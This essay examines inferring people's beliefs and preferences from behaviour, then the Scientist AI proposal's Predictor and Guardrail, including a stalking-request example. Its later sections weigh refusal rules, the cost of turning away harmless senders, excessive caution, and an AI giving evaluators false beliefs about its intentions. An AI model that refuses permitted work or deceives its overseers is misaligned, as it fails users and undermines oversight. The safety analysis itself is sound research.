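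*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that resembles charitable interpretation. When a doctor's decisions look poor in the records, the doctor may have seen something that nobody wrote down, such as that the patient looked pale. The method looks for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the decisions optimal. This seems a sensible place to start an inquiry, but the method would explain a real mistake in the same way.

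Davidson thought an interpreter could never begin without charity. Even if he was right, this shows only that interpreters need the assumption. To conclude that it is true, we would also have to accept his view that having beliefs and desires consists in being interpretable in this way. On that view, M would be a bad interpretation of Maya, not a hypothesis that might be correct. Even then, charity could be wrong about any particular belief of hers.

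### Scoring systems as agents

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) addresses whether it makes sense to describe a system as wanting anything, a question that comes before what it wants. A "device" description specifies directly how the system responds to its inputs, while an "agent" description specifies a goal and derives the responses from it. Given a prior over both kinds of description, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system is an agent.

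Suppose Maya always chooses the cabin. A device might follow any of four simple policies for the flat and the cabin, each with probability 1/4. An agent might have either of two goals, being at the cabin or at the flat, each with probability 1/2. If agents and devices are equally likely to begin with, the probability that Maya is an agent rises to 2/3.

The score depends on the list of goals. If she always stayed put, the probability that she is an agent rather than a device would be zero. Adding a dislike of driving as a third goal would raise it to 57%. If we also added a love of travelling back and forth, every policy would have its own goal, and the probability would stay at 50% whatever she did. Describing her in terms of goals is informative only because the list leaves out most possible goals.

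A high score also doesn't identify the goal without a further assumption. Agents that pursue the opposite of their goals would explain Maya's behaviour just as well as ordinary agents and get the same score. Orseau and colleagues define agents as pursuing their goals, so their method assumes that Maya pursues her goals rather than their opposite, and can't test whether she does.

### Normative assumptions or knowledge of human nature?

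People judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. Yet the theorem that any reward fits any policy applies to human observers too. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share priors that go beyond a preference for simplicity and aren't learned from observation. They call these priors normative assumptions and compare the problem to David Hume's claim that we can't derive what ought to be from what is.

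One reply is that these priors are ordinary knowledge about human minds. People forget things, can't see through walls and usually enjoy eating when they are hungry. Someone who knows this can conclude that Maya forgot her keys without relying on a norm. The comparison with Hume is also loose, because what Maya wants is a fact about her and may differ from what ought to happen.

An example from Armstrong and Mindermann helps test this reply. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has one particular pair of cards. Bob is playing very confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want to win money and think his cards are probably weaker. Or she may be in love with him, judge from his confidence that he has the winning pair, and want to flatter him by letting him win. She is perfectly rational under either explanation.

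Most people would bet that Alice wants the money, and they could defend this with experience, since poker players usually want to win. But they learned this by interpreting other players' behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that such interpretation already involves many normative assumptions. If they had interpreted every earlier player as a secret admirer, their experience would support the opposite conclusion about Alice.

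The same regress arises in all learning from experience, which has to start with some prior. Priors about minds are unusual because a false one may never lead to a false prediction, so experience may never correct it. Some of these priors concern questions of fact, such as whether Alice thinks Bob has the winning pair or whether Maya thinks the café is shut. Such priors are true or false even if behaviour can't settle which. Armstrong and Mindermann's term "normative" covers these priors as well as views about what counts as approximately rational behaviour. But whether a smoker's craving is part of what he wants or an obstacle to it may not be a question of fact. "Normative" accurately describes an assumption that settles how to treat the craving, but it is misleading when applied to a guess about what Alice believes.

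Agreement between people about what someone thinks or wants is weaker evidence if they share the same priors. Suppose ten judges say that Maya forgot her keys, and each is right 70% of the time in such cases. If their errors were independent, and the two answers equally likely to begin with, their agreement would support the verdict by about 4,800 to 1. If all ten rely on the same prior, they are right or wrong together, and the odds are 7 to 3, the same as for one judge. Armstrong and Mindermann explain the agreement by people's shared priors, so on their explanation the number of people who agree adds little evidence. The agreement is also inconsistent. Even someone's judgements of her own values can change with the order of the questions, and people tend to overlook their own biases.

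A better argument for the shared priors would appeal to how they evolved. Selection for predicting behaviour alone would not have favoured an ordinary account of people over its reversal, since both predict the same behaviour. But our ancestors also fed their children, comforted their friends and traded with strangers, and anyone who relied on a reversed account to do so would have done badly. This gives the priors some support where mistakes were harmful, as with hunger, pain and fear. The support is weaker where human goals differ from what evolution favoured, and there is hardly any for judgements about cigarettes, pensions or how many hours someone really wants to spend on her phone.

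## What further evidence can separate

An observer who only watches Maya's ordinary mornings needs a prior to choose between the four accounts of her. But an observer can often do more, such as see how she behaves when conditions change, give her a task with a known payoff, tell her something, ask her a question or even examine her brain. Each of these can rule out accounts that her ordinary behaviour leaves open, but only with some further assumption.

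### Watching the same person under different conditions

Rewards 1 and 2 fit Maya's summer trips to the cabin equally well. In winter, when snow blocks half her drives, she would set out on 78% of days under reward 1 and 91% under reward 2, so an observer who also sees her winter trips can tell which is right. Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this for a softmax planner whose policies are known in two environments with the same reward but different transition probabilities, discount factors or both. If the environments differ enough, at most one reward function fits both policies, apart from an added constant.

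"Enough" has an exact meaning here. Let p and β belong to one environment and p̃ and β̃ to the other. The pair is "value-distinguishing" if the equations

w(s) − β Σ p(s'|s, a) w(s') = w̃(s) − β̃ Σ p̃(s'|s, a) w̃(s'), for every state s and action a,

hold only when w or w̃ is the same in all states. Each side is the amount that shaping subtracts from the reward in one of the environments. If the equations had any other solution, the same change to the reward would leave both policies as they were. In Maya's case, staying put has the same result in both seasons, which forces w and w̃ to be equal. Driving out has different results, and the two sides then agree only if w is the same at the flat and the cabin. Summer and winter together therefore determine her reward.

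They can also show that the model is wrong. On winter days at the cabin, Maya stays there 93% of the time under Reward 1 and 85% under Reward 2. If she set out from the flat on 78% of days but stayed at the cabin on only 85%, no reward would fit both seasons. Either her tastes would depend on the weather or she would not plan the way we assumed.

The theorem assumes that we know both policies exactly. If snow blocked only 1% of drives, how often she sets out would differ by less than 0.2 percentage points between the two rewards, and we would need to observe more than 100,000 days at the flat to detect the difference reliably.

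It also assumes we know what Maya believes about the snow. Suppose she thinks only one drive in four gets through, when half do. Then a reward of 0.85 for driving out, 3.15 for staying at the cabin, 2.3 for driving home and 0 for staying at the flat fits both seasons exactly as well as Reward 1 with an accurate belief. A second environment removes the ambiguity due to shaping, but here it also introduces a new belief, and a change in that belief can offset a change in the reward.

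A deadline can substitute for a second environment. Cao and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, behaviour over a fixed period determines a constant reward up to an added constant, provided we know what the final position is worth. Suppose Maya's lease on both places ends tomorrow and she doesn't care where she finishes. Under Reward 1 she has no reason to drive to the cabin, and the probability that she does is 50%. Under Reward 2 she still enjoys the drive, so the probability is 95%.

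*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives exact conditions under which an observer needs only two environments, or only three. Amin and Singh show that, if the planner is perfect, an experimenter who can design any environment needs only a few to remove the experimental ambiguity. If the choice of environments is restricted, the experimenter can get nearly as much information as possible with a simple method that picks one environment at a time.

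### People with different planning horizons

Data from different people can substitute for data from different environments if the people want the same thing. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) consider experts who share a reward but have different, unknown discount factors. For example, some doctors take patients off ventilators sooner than others, perhaps because they give more weight to immediate changes in the patient's condition.

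Yao and colleagues assumed that reward depends only on the state, and simulated three softmax experts in each of three small worlds. They tried combinations of discount factors in steps of 0.01. In all three worlds, only the true discount factors allowed a reward to reproduce the experts' policies. With two experts in the simplest world, however, every pair of discount factors they tried had a reward that fitted perfectly, and about 40% of these rewards did badly on new tasks. The evidence is therefore more limited than Rawat and Rust suggest when they cite this work as showing that such experts reveal both the reward and the discount factors.

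A third expert helps because each expert adds an equation for every state-action pair, but only one unknown value per state and one unknown discount factor. This is a good reason to expect identification with many experts, but not a proof. The doctors might also differ in what they want. For example, one who removes ventilators early may be as patient as her colleagues but more worried about infections.

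These results don't help if any planner is allowed. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a state can include a person's whole history, so it can also include the season. Maya's summer and winter policies then become one policy in a larger environment, and their theorem that any reward fits any policy still applies. Adding seasons, deadlines or countries extends the policy but doesn't rule out any reward.

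### When the payoff is known

If we know what people want, we can learn about their beliefs from their choices. Professional tennis looks like a good case, since players have strong reasons to win. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) studies how elite players choose between serving to the receiver's left, right or body. It assumes that the server cares only about winning the service game, the series of points in which he serves. His relevant beliefs are then about how likely a serve in each direction is to land in, and how likely he is to go on to win the point. The paper estimates the true chances from match records, and also estimates what a server would have to believe for his choices to make sense.

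The servers could have done much better. Nadal won about 71% of his service games against Djokovic, and he would have won 91.5% with the best choice of serve directions if Djokovic hadn't adapted. Anderson and colleagues attribute such shortfalls mainly to false beliefs about the two players' strengths, and much less to an inability to optimise.

The beliefs we infer from a server's choices, however, depend on how far ahead we assume he plans. Anderson and colleagues compared servers who think about the whole game, the current point or only the current serve. Nadal won 79% of his service games against Federer. If he planned for the whole game, his choices would imply beliefs that gave him a 64% chance of winning one, which is much too pessimistic. If he planned one point at a time, they would imply 81%, which is about right.

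The researchers had statistical reasons for preferring shorter horizons. Of the ten pairings they examined most closely, whole-game planning did best in one, point-by-point planning in four and serve-by-serve planning in three. A model with no planner did best in the other two. But their method requires the same probabilities to explain both where a player serves and how the points turn out. It therefore favours planners that imply the player's beliefs are nearly accurate, and choices alone would not support that assumption.

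The payoff is also open to question. *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition* (Dupuy, 2026) used the same database to study how much risk players take when they serve. A risky serve wins more points outright but misses more often, while a safe one leads to more rallies. Klaassen and Magnus had earlier found that players don't strike the best balance between the two, and treated the difference as a small inefficiency. Dupuy instead assumes that players optimise perfectly but may enjoy winning a rally more than winning with an unreturned serve. On that assumption, 119 of 151 players put extra weight on rallies, 76 of them by a statistically significant amount. Without that extra weight, they would win about 0.4 percentage points more of their service points, which would be worth $33,000 in expected prize money at the 2025 US Open.

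A cautious serve can count as a mistake or a taste, depending on which assumption the economist makes. A taste of the size Dupuy estimates could explain little of Nadal's loss against Djokovic. If every point were equally hard, winning 91.5% of games instead of 71% would mean winning about 71% of points instead of 59%. But if a player chose a direction because it led to better rallies, Anderson and colleagues' method would attribute the choice to a false belief.

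Researchers can also tell people which goal to pursue. In *Inferring control objectives in a virtual balancing task in humans and monkeys*, people balanced a virtual object after hearing which of two control objectives to use. The researchers simulated both objectives to predict how behaviour would differ, and confirmed that they could use these differences to identify which instruction a person had received. They then used the same differences to infer the objectives of monkeys, which they could not instruct. This inference assumes that a monkey with a given objective behaves like a person with the same one. The assumption is plausible because the two species behaved similarly under matched conditions.

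### Telling Maya that the café is open

A change in someone's beliefs can separate accounts that no amount of ordinary behaviour could. Suppose a friend tells Maya that A is open, and she still walks on to B. This has probability 0.88 under H1, H3 and M, but 0.0009 under H2. Multiplying these probabilities by the priors and rescaling gives the second row of the table.

| | H1 | H2 | H3 | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
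| Before | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Told that A is open, goes to B | 0.75 | 0.0003 | 0.24 | 0.0125 |
| Then told on 100 mornings that A is closed, goes there on 5 | 0.983 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 | 0.016 |

One morning nearly rules out H2, which a thousand ordinary mornings left at a probability of 0.20. It also lowers the average value of A from 2.97 to 1.21 but hardly changes that of B, so a helper choosing for Maya should now take her to B.

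The odds between H1, H3 and M stay the same. To separate H1 from H3, the observer can have someone tell her that A is closed. She should then still go to A by mistake on 4.7% of mornings under H1, but on only 0.25% under H3. Five such visits in 100 mornings would favour H1 over H3 by more than 30,000 to 1.

M remains at one sixtieth of the probability of H1, as in the prior, and no message could change that.

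This assumes that Maya believed her friend. Suppose there is a 10% chance that she doesn't believe anything he tells her. The probability of H2 is then about 2.5%, nearly a hundred times higher than before. Repeating the message on other mornings would not help, because if Maya loves A but never believes her friend, she behaves just as she would under H1. The observer would do better to take her to the door of A and let her look inside.

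### Asking people what they believe

Asking people about their beliefs is often easier than changing those beliefs. In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski argued that economists should use surveys to measure people's expectations as numerical probabilities, instead of assuming that those expectations are accurate. Choices combined with measured expectations can reveal preferences that choices alone could not.

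For example, Ines and Omar will each pay up to £2 for a ticket that pays £10 if it rains. If Ines says the chance of rain is 20% and Omar says 50%, an observer can work out how much each of them values money when it rains. Relative to a pound spent on the ticket, a pound received when it rains is worth 2/(0.2 × 10) = 1 to Ines and 2/(0.5 × 10) = 0.4 to Omar. These values are wrong if the stated probabilities are wrong. If Omar really thought the chance was 40% and rounded up, his correct figure would be 0.5. Some people also say "50%" when they mean that they have no idea.

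A deeper objection is that speech is also behaviour. What Omar says depends on his beliefs, but also on what he wants from the conversation and how he decides what to say. The same objection applies to the hypothetical choices that Schmeidler, Karni and Vind used to separate beliefs from values, since people can only say what they would choose.

Suppose Maya says, "I know A is open, I just like B better." If she would say this 90% of the time under H1 and 1% of the time under H2, the odds in favour of H1 rise from 3:1 to 270:1. But under H2 she might be embarrassed to admit that she had never checked, and say the same thing 30% of the time. Then the odds rise only to 9:1. The difference comes entirely from what we assume about why she speaks.

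Unless we assume something about how Maya chooses her words, we cannot learn anything about what she wants from her answers, because they are another part of her policy. Her statement is consistent with M, for example, in which she prefers A but gives the answer she likes less, just as she goes to the café she likes less.

In practice, statements are still very good evidence, because we can check many of them. An observer might ask Maya which day A closes, what she paid yesterday and where she lives. If she is right every time, we can reasonably trust her when she says how likely A is to be open. Trusting what she says about her tastes takes a further assumption, because no record can confirm the answer. People also have more reason to mislead others, or themselves, about how much they enjoy drinking than about a café's opening hours.

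### Looking inside

Brain data can reveal some of what behaviour hides, because the accounts of Maya describe different processes that lead to the same choice. In *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, monkeys moved a cursor using only the activity of their neurons. The researchers chose the rule that turned this activity into movement. They call an animal's idea of that rule its internal model, which could be wrong. When the cursor went the wrong way, the animal's neural activity was often right for the rule it seemed to have in mind.

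The cursor's path alone would not have shown this, because many patterns of neural activity produce the same movement. Suppose the cursor moves by the sum of two neurons' activity, but the animal's internal model counts the second neuron twice. Activity of 3 and 1 moves the cursor by 4, and so does activity of 1 and 3, but the animal expects a movement of 5 in the first case and 7 in the second. Recording the neurons therefore lets researchers distinguish an animal with a false belief from one that is aiming badly. As in the tennis study, they infer beliefs by assuming the goal, which here is to reach the target.

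In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about an agent, which bear on whether a recording could also show its goal. "Black-box" knowledge covers what the agent does in every situation. "White-box" knowledge also covers the algorithm that produces this behaviour. "Structured white-box" knowledge adds labels identifying which parts of the algorithm are beliefs, which are preferences and which select actions.

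Armstrong accepts that a preference for simplicity works well for choosing among algorithms that produce the same behaviour. But he thinks it fails for choosing among sets of labels that fit the same algorithm. For example, one could swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences", or call nearly the whole algorithm an action selector, which gives the indifferent planner again.

Suppose a scan finds a signal in Maya's brain that is stronger for B than for A, and a circuit that picks the option with the stronger signal. This looks like evidence for H1. A defender of M could reply that the signal represents dislike and that the circuit picks whatever she dislikes most. To answer this, we would have to point to other effects of the signal, such as making her smile or want to come back, and assume that these are signs of liking.

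Armstrong calls such assumptions "structural" and suggests several, including that preferences change more slowly than beliefs. This assumption would work for Maya under H2, because hearing that A is open immediately changes her estimate of the chance but not her love of the place. But it would mislabel a lifelong superstition as a preference and a sudden craving as a belief. Armstrong therefore wants to combine many assumptions, so that only something that is clearly a preference could satisfy them all.

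Some theories of the brain distinguish beliefs from goals in an unusual way. *What is value* shows how active inference, a theory of perception and action, can replace the costs that an agent tries to avoid with prior beliefs. On this view, Maya walks to B because she expects to be there and acts to make that expectation come true. A neuroscientist who accepted this theory could agree with a colleague about what every neuron does, yet use the word "belief" for something the colleague called a goal.

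A reader of Armstrong's post argued that the usual division is more than a habit of human observers. When ice hockey teams change ends after the first period, a description that separates the players' goals from their skills needs only one change, while a list of their movements has to be rewritten entirely. This is a good reason to expect a machine that predicts people in many situations to represent something like goals. Armstrong replied that people may find this division simple only because they already have a theory of mind, and that the question needs empirical work.

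Even if the machine finds such a division, it may not be the one we need to help someone. Brain data could show when a smoker's craving arises and how it overrides his plan to quit, but not whether we should count the craving among the things he wants.

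## What a Scientist AI can and cannot say about people's minds

Brain recordings are rare, so a machine learning about millions of people would have to rely mostly on what they have written. People write for many reasons besides telling the truth. The Scientist AI is a plan for learning from such text without imitating it or assuming it is true. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues specify what each part must do but leave much of the engineering undecided. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, is trying to build the system.

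### From a message to a probability

Suppose Maya texts a friend, "A is closed again." A language model trained on the message would learn to write similar ones. The Scientist AI would learn from the statement that Maya sent this message on a certain day, which is true whether or not A is closed. Bengio and colleagues call this contextualisation. It turns most human writing into "communication acts", which record who said what and when, and reserves plain factual statements for measurements, the results of computations and proofs. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. A language model trained on it would repeat the claim, whereas a model trained on contextualised data would mainly learn more about the people who make it.

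The system explains these records with causal models, written as programs. In one program, Maya's message might depend on whether she believes A is closed, and that belief might depend on whether she saw a sign in the street. The prior gives every causal model some probability, and Bengio and colleagues suggest that it should favour short ones. They also require every future event to share its mechanism with some past event. This requirement is reasonable for physics, but for people it resembles Shah and colleagues' assumption that a person plans the same way across tasks.

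Conditioning the prior on the dataset D_n gives the posterior, P_n. The Predictor is a neural network that approximates P_n. Given a context x and a statement y, it returns Q(y | x), an estimate of the probability that y is true. Whenever somebody makes a claim, the Explainer has to include the truth of that claim among the hidden statements it proposes. For Maya's message, the Predictor would therefore have to assign a probability to "A is closed", and perhaps also to "Maya doesn't want to meet her friend there".

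The last part is the Guardrail, which estimates how much releasing an answer would raise the probability of a specified harm. If the increase is too large, it withholds the answer. It could check the actions of other AI systems in the same way.

Contextualisation deals well with the problem that speech is also behaviour, because it never treats what Maya says about herself as a fact about her. But the system still has to infer why she said it, and it relies on its prior to do so.

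### How much the data can reveal

Bengio and colleagues call a statement observable if someone could observe it directly or deduce it from things people observe. This excludes statements about intentions, thoughts and beliefs.

Requirement 3.16 in their paper concerns how informative the data must be. Let W be the causal model and O the set of observable variables. The mutual information I(D_n; W) measures, in bits, how much we can learn about W from the dataset. As the dataset grows, it has to approach what we could learn from all the observable variables together:

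I(D_n; W) → I(O; W).

Suppose that the four accounts of Maya are the only possible causal models, with prior probabilities of 0.60, 0.20, 0.19 and 0.01. Finding out which is true would take 1.43 bits of information on average. Her behaviour after someone tells her that A is open or closed can separate H1, H2 and H3, but no observable event separates H1 from M, so the observable variables can provide at most 1.35 bits on average. A dataset that provided all 1.35 bits would meet the requirement and still leave H1 60 times as probable as M, as it was in the prior.

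A record of ordinary mornings would not meet the requirement, because it does not rule out H2 even though some possible observation could. The requirement is an assumption about the data, and the internet may not satisfy it.

Bengio and colleagues accept that we cannot tell some causal models apart, but the ambiguity in their example, mass in kilograms or in pounds, is harmless. H1 and M, however, imply opposite answers about which café Maya likes better.

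### An honest report of the posterior

The paper's accuracy results vary widely in what they guarantee for such questions. Proposition 4.16 covers observable statements whose truth follows from the data, such as the result of a long calculation. With enough data and computing power, the Predictor can sort these into true, false and unknown about as well as an ideal Bayesian could. "Maya likes B better" is not a statement of this kind, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. Bengio and colleagues point out that the proposition doesn't apply to most statements.

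The result can be extended by asking what probability P_n gives to a claim about someone's mind, instead of whether the claim is true. We may never know whether Maya likes B better, but the prior and the dataset determine exactly what probability P_n gives to it. The statement "P_n gives this a probability between 0.75 and 0.85" is therefore true or false, and a system with enough computing power could find out which. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) makes the same change for forecasts of harm. Claim 4.18 in the 2026 paper allows for error in the Predictor. If the Predictor's answers are within δ of the posterior, and an answer lies between l + δ and h − δ, then the posterior lies between l and h.

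After any number of ordinary mornings, the posterior probability that Maya likes B better is the sum of the probabilities of H1 and H3, 0.60 + 0.19 = 0.79. A Predictor accurate to within 0.02 would output between 0.77 and 0.81. The observer who started with 0.97 on H1 and 0.01 on each of the others has a posterior of 0.98, so a Predictor trained to match that one would output at least 0.96. The two Predictors give different probabilities even though they learned from the same data and neither made an error. The margin δ covers only the error that comes from limited computing. A bigger computer would shrink δ, but the Predictors would still differ because their priors differ.

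This fits Bengio and colleagues' definition of honesty, under which a Predictor's answers depend on the prior, the set of models and the data, and not on the effects the answers will have. They say that the posterior can be mistaken if the prior is bad or the data are insufficient. So an honest Predictor's answers about Maya will not be chosen to mislead us, but they may still be wrong.

They also describe an honest Predictor as calibrated. We can check a weather forecaster's calibration by counting how often it rains when she gives rain a 79% chance. Suppose a Predictor gave a probability of 0.79 that M correctly describes each of a thousand people like Maya. Telling them all that A is open and seeing who changes course could help with part of the question, but nobody could count how many of them M describes correctly.

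### Help from ordinary language

The Scientist AI's hidden variables are sentences, and the words in them also occur in millions of other places. This gives it one resource that Armstrong and Mindermann's planners and rewards lack, since those are bare programs in which only a plus or minus sign distinguishes liking from disliking.

Bengio and colleagues assume (Assumption 4.10) that the most probable causal models will usually explain what people say by facts about the world, because one fact can explain many separate statements. For example, Maya's belief that A is closed would explain her message, her walk to B and her question about opening hours. This is a good reason to expect a world model to contain beliefs and desires, but it doesn't favour H1 over M, since both explain what she does by what she likes and how she chooses.

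Assumption 4.11 is that, with enough data and computing power, the Predictor will not confidently rule out the intended meaning of such sentences. Part of the argument for it is that giving a familiar word a different, hidden meaning makes a model longer. This counts against M. When Maya writes that it is raining, the simplest explanation is usually that it is raining. When she writes that she likes B better, M's explanation is that she likes A better and reports the opposite. M therefore needs an extra rule to reverse people's reports about their tastes but not their reports about the weather. If that rule took 10 bits to state, a simplicity prior would make M about 1,000 times less probable.

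The argument works only if the prior assigns higher probability to models in which words keep their meaning and people mostly describe their tastes correctly. This assumption amounts to Davidson's principle of charity. It is sensible, but Maya's behaviour cannot confirm it.

Language helps least when people disagree about how to use a phrase, as they may when discussing what a smoker "really wants". Bengio and colleagues require the Predictor to represent such ambiguity as uncertainty, and promise accuracy only for claims that have a definite truth value. Even when everyone agrees on what "Maya thinks A is closed" means, we may not know whether it is true.

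Bengio and colleagues call both assumptions premises that builders should test. They suggest checking, for example, that the Predictor gives the same answer to paraphrases and does not accept contradictory statements. A Predictor that reversed everyone's tastes could pass these two tests, because paraphrases would still get the same answer and contradictory statements would still be rejected. In his 2025 talk, Bengio said he could not completely rule out that the meaning of the hidden variables drifts, and suggested comparing them with how an ordinary language model understands the same words. That comparison would expose a general reversal by holding the Predictor to human usage, which includes whatever people assume about one another's minds.

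### A request with two possible aims

The prior can matter a great deal even when the hypotheses are ordinary. Suppose a man asks an AI assistant to find out when a named woman usually leaves work. He may be planning a surprise party or stalking her, and he would be equally likely to send this message in either case. If the assistant answers, the probability that she comes to harm is 0.001 if he is planning a party and 0.3 if he is stalking her.

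Since the message fits both aims equally well, it leaves their odds unchanged. If m is the prior probability that the sender is a stalker, the probability of harm is

(1 − m) × 0.001 + m × 0.3.

The probability of harm is 0.004 with m = 0.01 and 0.031 with m = 0.1. A guardrail that blocks any answer with a probability of harm above 0.01 would release the answer under the first prior and withhold it under the second. The decision changes at m = 0.03.

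The Guardrail in the 2026 paper compares odds, which makes it less sensitive to m but doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a stalker who got no answer would still harm her with probability 0.1, because he might learn her hours another way. Answering then multiplies the odds of harm by 2.0 if m = 0.01 and by 2.9 if m = 0.1. A limit of 2.5 would again give opposite decisions for the two values of m.

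Bengio and colleagues' main safety theorem does not bear on this choice. Under certain assumptions about training, it bounds the probability of getting a Predictor whose answers add more than an accepted amount of risk, even behind the Guardrail. But it measures that risk by P_n, so if P_n gives too little probability to stalkers, a Predictor that matches it exactly can count as safe. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that whether the posterior recognises the relevant hazards is a separate question. The paper's press release, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), says the argument does not cover "one-off honest mistakes". A prior that makes good intentions too probable would produce a worse kind of honest mistake, because the system would repeat it with every stalker who asked.

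### What records of harm can correct

Stalkers and party planners send the same message, but the outcomes differ. Suppose the assistant has answered 100 such requests and harm followed three of them. That result favours m = 0.1 over m = 0.01 by about 33 to 1, so a modest record can correct a prior that was wrong by a factor of ten.

The correction applies more to the forecast of harm than to the account of who is sending the requests. A harm rate of 0.031 is about what would result if 10% of senders were stalkers and 30% of those did harm, or if 5% were stalkers and 60% of those did harm. Which of these is true doesn't affect whether the assistant should answer the next request, but it would matter to anyone deciding whether to report the sender to the police.

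Records also make it easier to correct too much trust than too much suspicion. If m is too low, the assistant answers, people get hurt, and the records show it. Bengio and colleagues keep such results out of the current training run but allow them into the dataset for a later one. If m is too high, the assistant refuses every request, so the records don't show how many were harmless. To find out, somebody else would have to answer similar requests and record what happened.

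When two theories predict the same records, no record can correct the prior's preference between them. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about guardrails. One theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when someone records harm. As long as the recording works, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the prior. If the recording fails, the evidence will tend to favour the theory about records, because the system learns from records.

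Those two theories can at least make different predictions, and someone might later discover an injury that nobody wrote down, but H1 and M always make the same predictions. Suppose the designers define harm as taking Maya to the café she likes less, and a helper takes her to A. That is harmful under H1 and kind under M. If she complains and refuses to go again, we still can't tell which theory is right, because both predicted it.

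### Asking about outcomes, or under several priors

One response is to ask the Predictor only about observable outcomes. The Guardrail's question would then be whether the woman will be injured, not whether the sender is a stalker. The Predictor's answer would still depend on m, but it could be corrected using records, and hypotheses like M would play no part.

The drawback is that many harms are not observable in this way. Bengio and colleagues discuss harmful events that include severe damage to the mental health of a chatbot's users, and an AI system giving its evaluators false beliefs about its intentions. The designers could use questionnaire results in place of mental health, but a chatbot might then persuade people to give healthier answers without making them any healthier.

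Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a restriction that looks similar, under which members of the public could ask only about facts and not about the behaviour of agents. It is meant to prevent misuse, such as asking what an expert chemist would do in the user's position. It would be a poor remedy for uncertainty about minds because, taken literally, it forbids asking which café Maya will go to tomorrow, which the data can answer, but may allow asking whether she likes A.

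Another possibility is to report the probability of harm under several priors. If m is between 0.01 and 0.1, the probability of harm is between 0.004 and 0.031. An operator would see how much the probability depends on the prior. But someone has to choose the range for m, and if m could be anything, the probability of harm could be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.3. The operator is also left to decide if the range of probabilities contains the threshold.

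The 2026 design has only one prior, which Bengio and colleagues want to be broad and "epistemically neutral". They mainly mean that the resulting probabilities should not depend on whether deploying the Predictor would have good or bad effects. Priors of 0.01 and 0.1 on stalking could both be neutral in that sense. Querying the one Predictor for the probability of harm given each aim would be an easy way to get some of the benefit of several priors. An operator who saw those probabilities, 0.001 and 0.3, next to the system's estimate of m could then replace that estimate with a better one.

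### Refusing when in doubt

In his talk, Bengio recommends that we not take an action if the system isn't sure whether it is harmful. We can estimate the effects of this rule in the stalking example. Suppose 1,000 people send the request and 10 of them are stalkers. Refusing them all lowers each stalker's chance of doing harm from 0.3 to 0.1, which prevents two cases of harm on average, but it also turns away 990 people who are planning parties. If 100 of the 1,000 are stalkers, refusing prevents 20 cases on average and turns away 900 people. The assistant could ask each sender why he wants to know, but a stalker could also say he is planning a party.

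Refusing to answer can also be dangerous. A parent may ask what dose of a medicine is poisonous because a child has just swallowed some. For their Guardrail, Bengio and colleagues explicitly assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, and they say that situations where it isn't need a separate analysis.

A rule of refusing when uncertain protects a system only if its posterior reflects the uncertainty. The observer with 0.97 on H1 has little doubt about which café Maya likes, so it has little reason to refuse. If that confidence came from a bad prior, the observer should refuse, but the rule would not make it do so.

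### The worst plausible hypothesis

The 2024 paper develops a stricter form of caution, using the example of a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If we always act on the committee's highest estimate of harm, we will never underestimate the risk.

In practice some theories are more plausible than others, so the method needs a cut-off α. It keeps a theory if its posterior probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The estimate is then the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory predicts. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ this estimate is never too low, however long the system runs. This theorem holds even if two theories give the same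 probabilities to the data, as H1 and M do. Their simpler theorem for independent data assumes that no two theories do so.

If we treat the two possible aims as theories, the method gives these results for the request about the woman's working hours.

| Method | Harm if m = 0.01 | Harm if m = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over both aims | 0.004 | 0.031 |
| Worst plausible aim, α = 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.3 |
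| Worst plausible aim, α = 0.005 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

At α = 0.005, the guardrail blocks the request under both priors. At α = 0.05, the result depends on the prior even more than the average does, because the prior determines whether stalking is on the list.

Bengio and colleagues measured the trade-off between safety and reward in a simulated game with ten slot machines, which explode and end the game if they pay out too much. With α close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so the player rarely died but won little. With α close to one, it rarely intervened and the player often died. For values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that averages over the posterior, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The researchers list excessive caution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour. For accounts like M, that would help only if the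 system accepted the mentor's view of what is harmless, which is again an assumption about people. They also say that finding the set of plausible theories is much harder than approximating the posterior.

The note *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* objects that the guarantee is void if the true theory is not among those the system considers. It argues that checking whether the true theory is included would mean checking that the whole world model is adequate, which is the problem the guarantee was supposed to solve. This is right about the bound on harm, and Bengio and colleagues state the condition themselves. But the note goes too far in saying that nothing is left when the condition fails. For independent data, the posterior still settles on the theories whose predictions come closest to the truth, although a theory can predict people's behaviour very well and still be wrong about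 what harms them.

When accounts make identical predictions, worst-case reasoning can block every option. Suppose a helper has to choose a café for Maya and wants the guarantee to hold with 95% probability. If H3 is true, α has to be below 0.05 × 0.19 = 0.0095. M has a probability of 0.01, which is above that limit, so it stays on the list. Taking Maya to A would then be harmful under H1, and taking her to B would be harmful under M. Telling her that A is open could remove H2, under which B would also be harmful, but it would not remove M. The helper could choose a café only if the designers had ruled M out beforehand.
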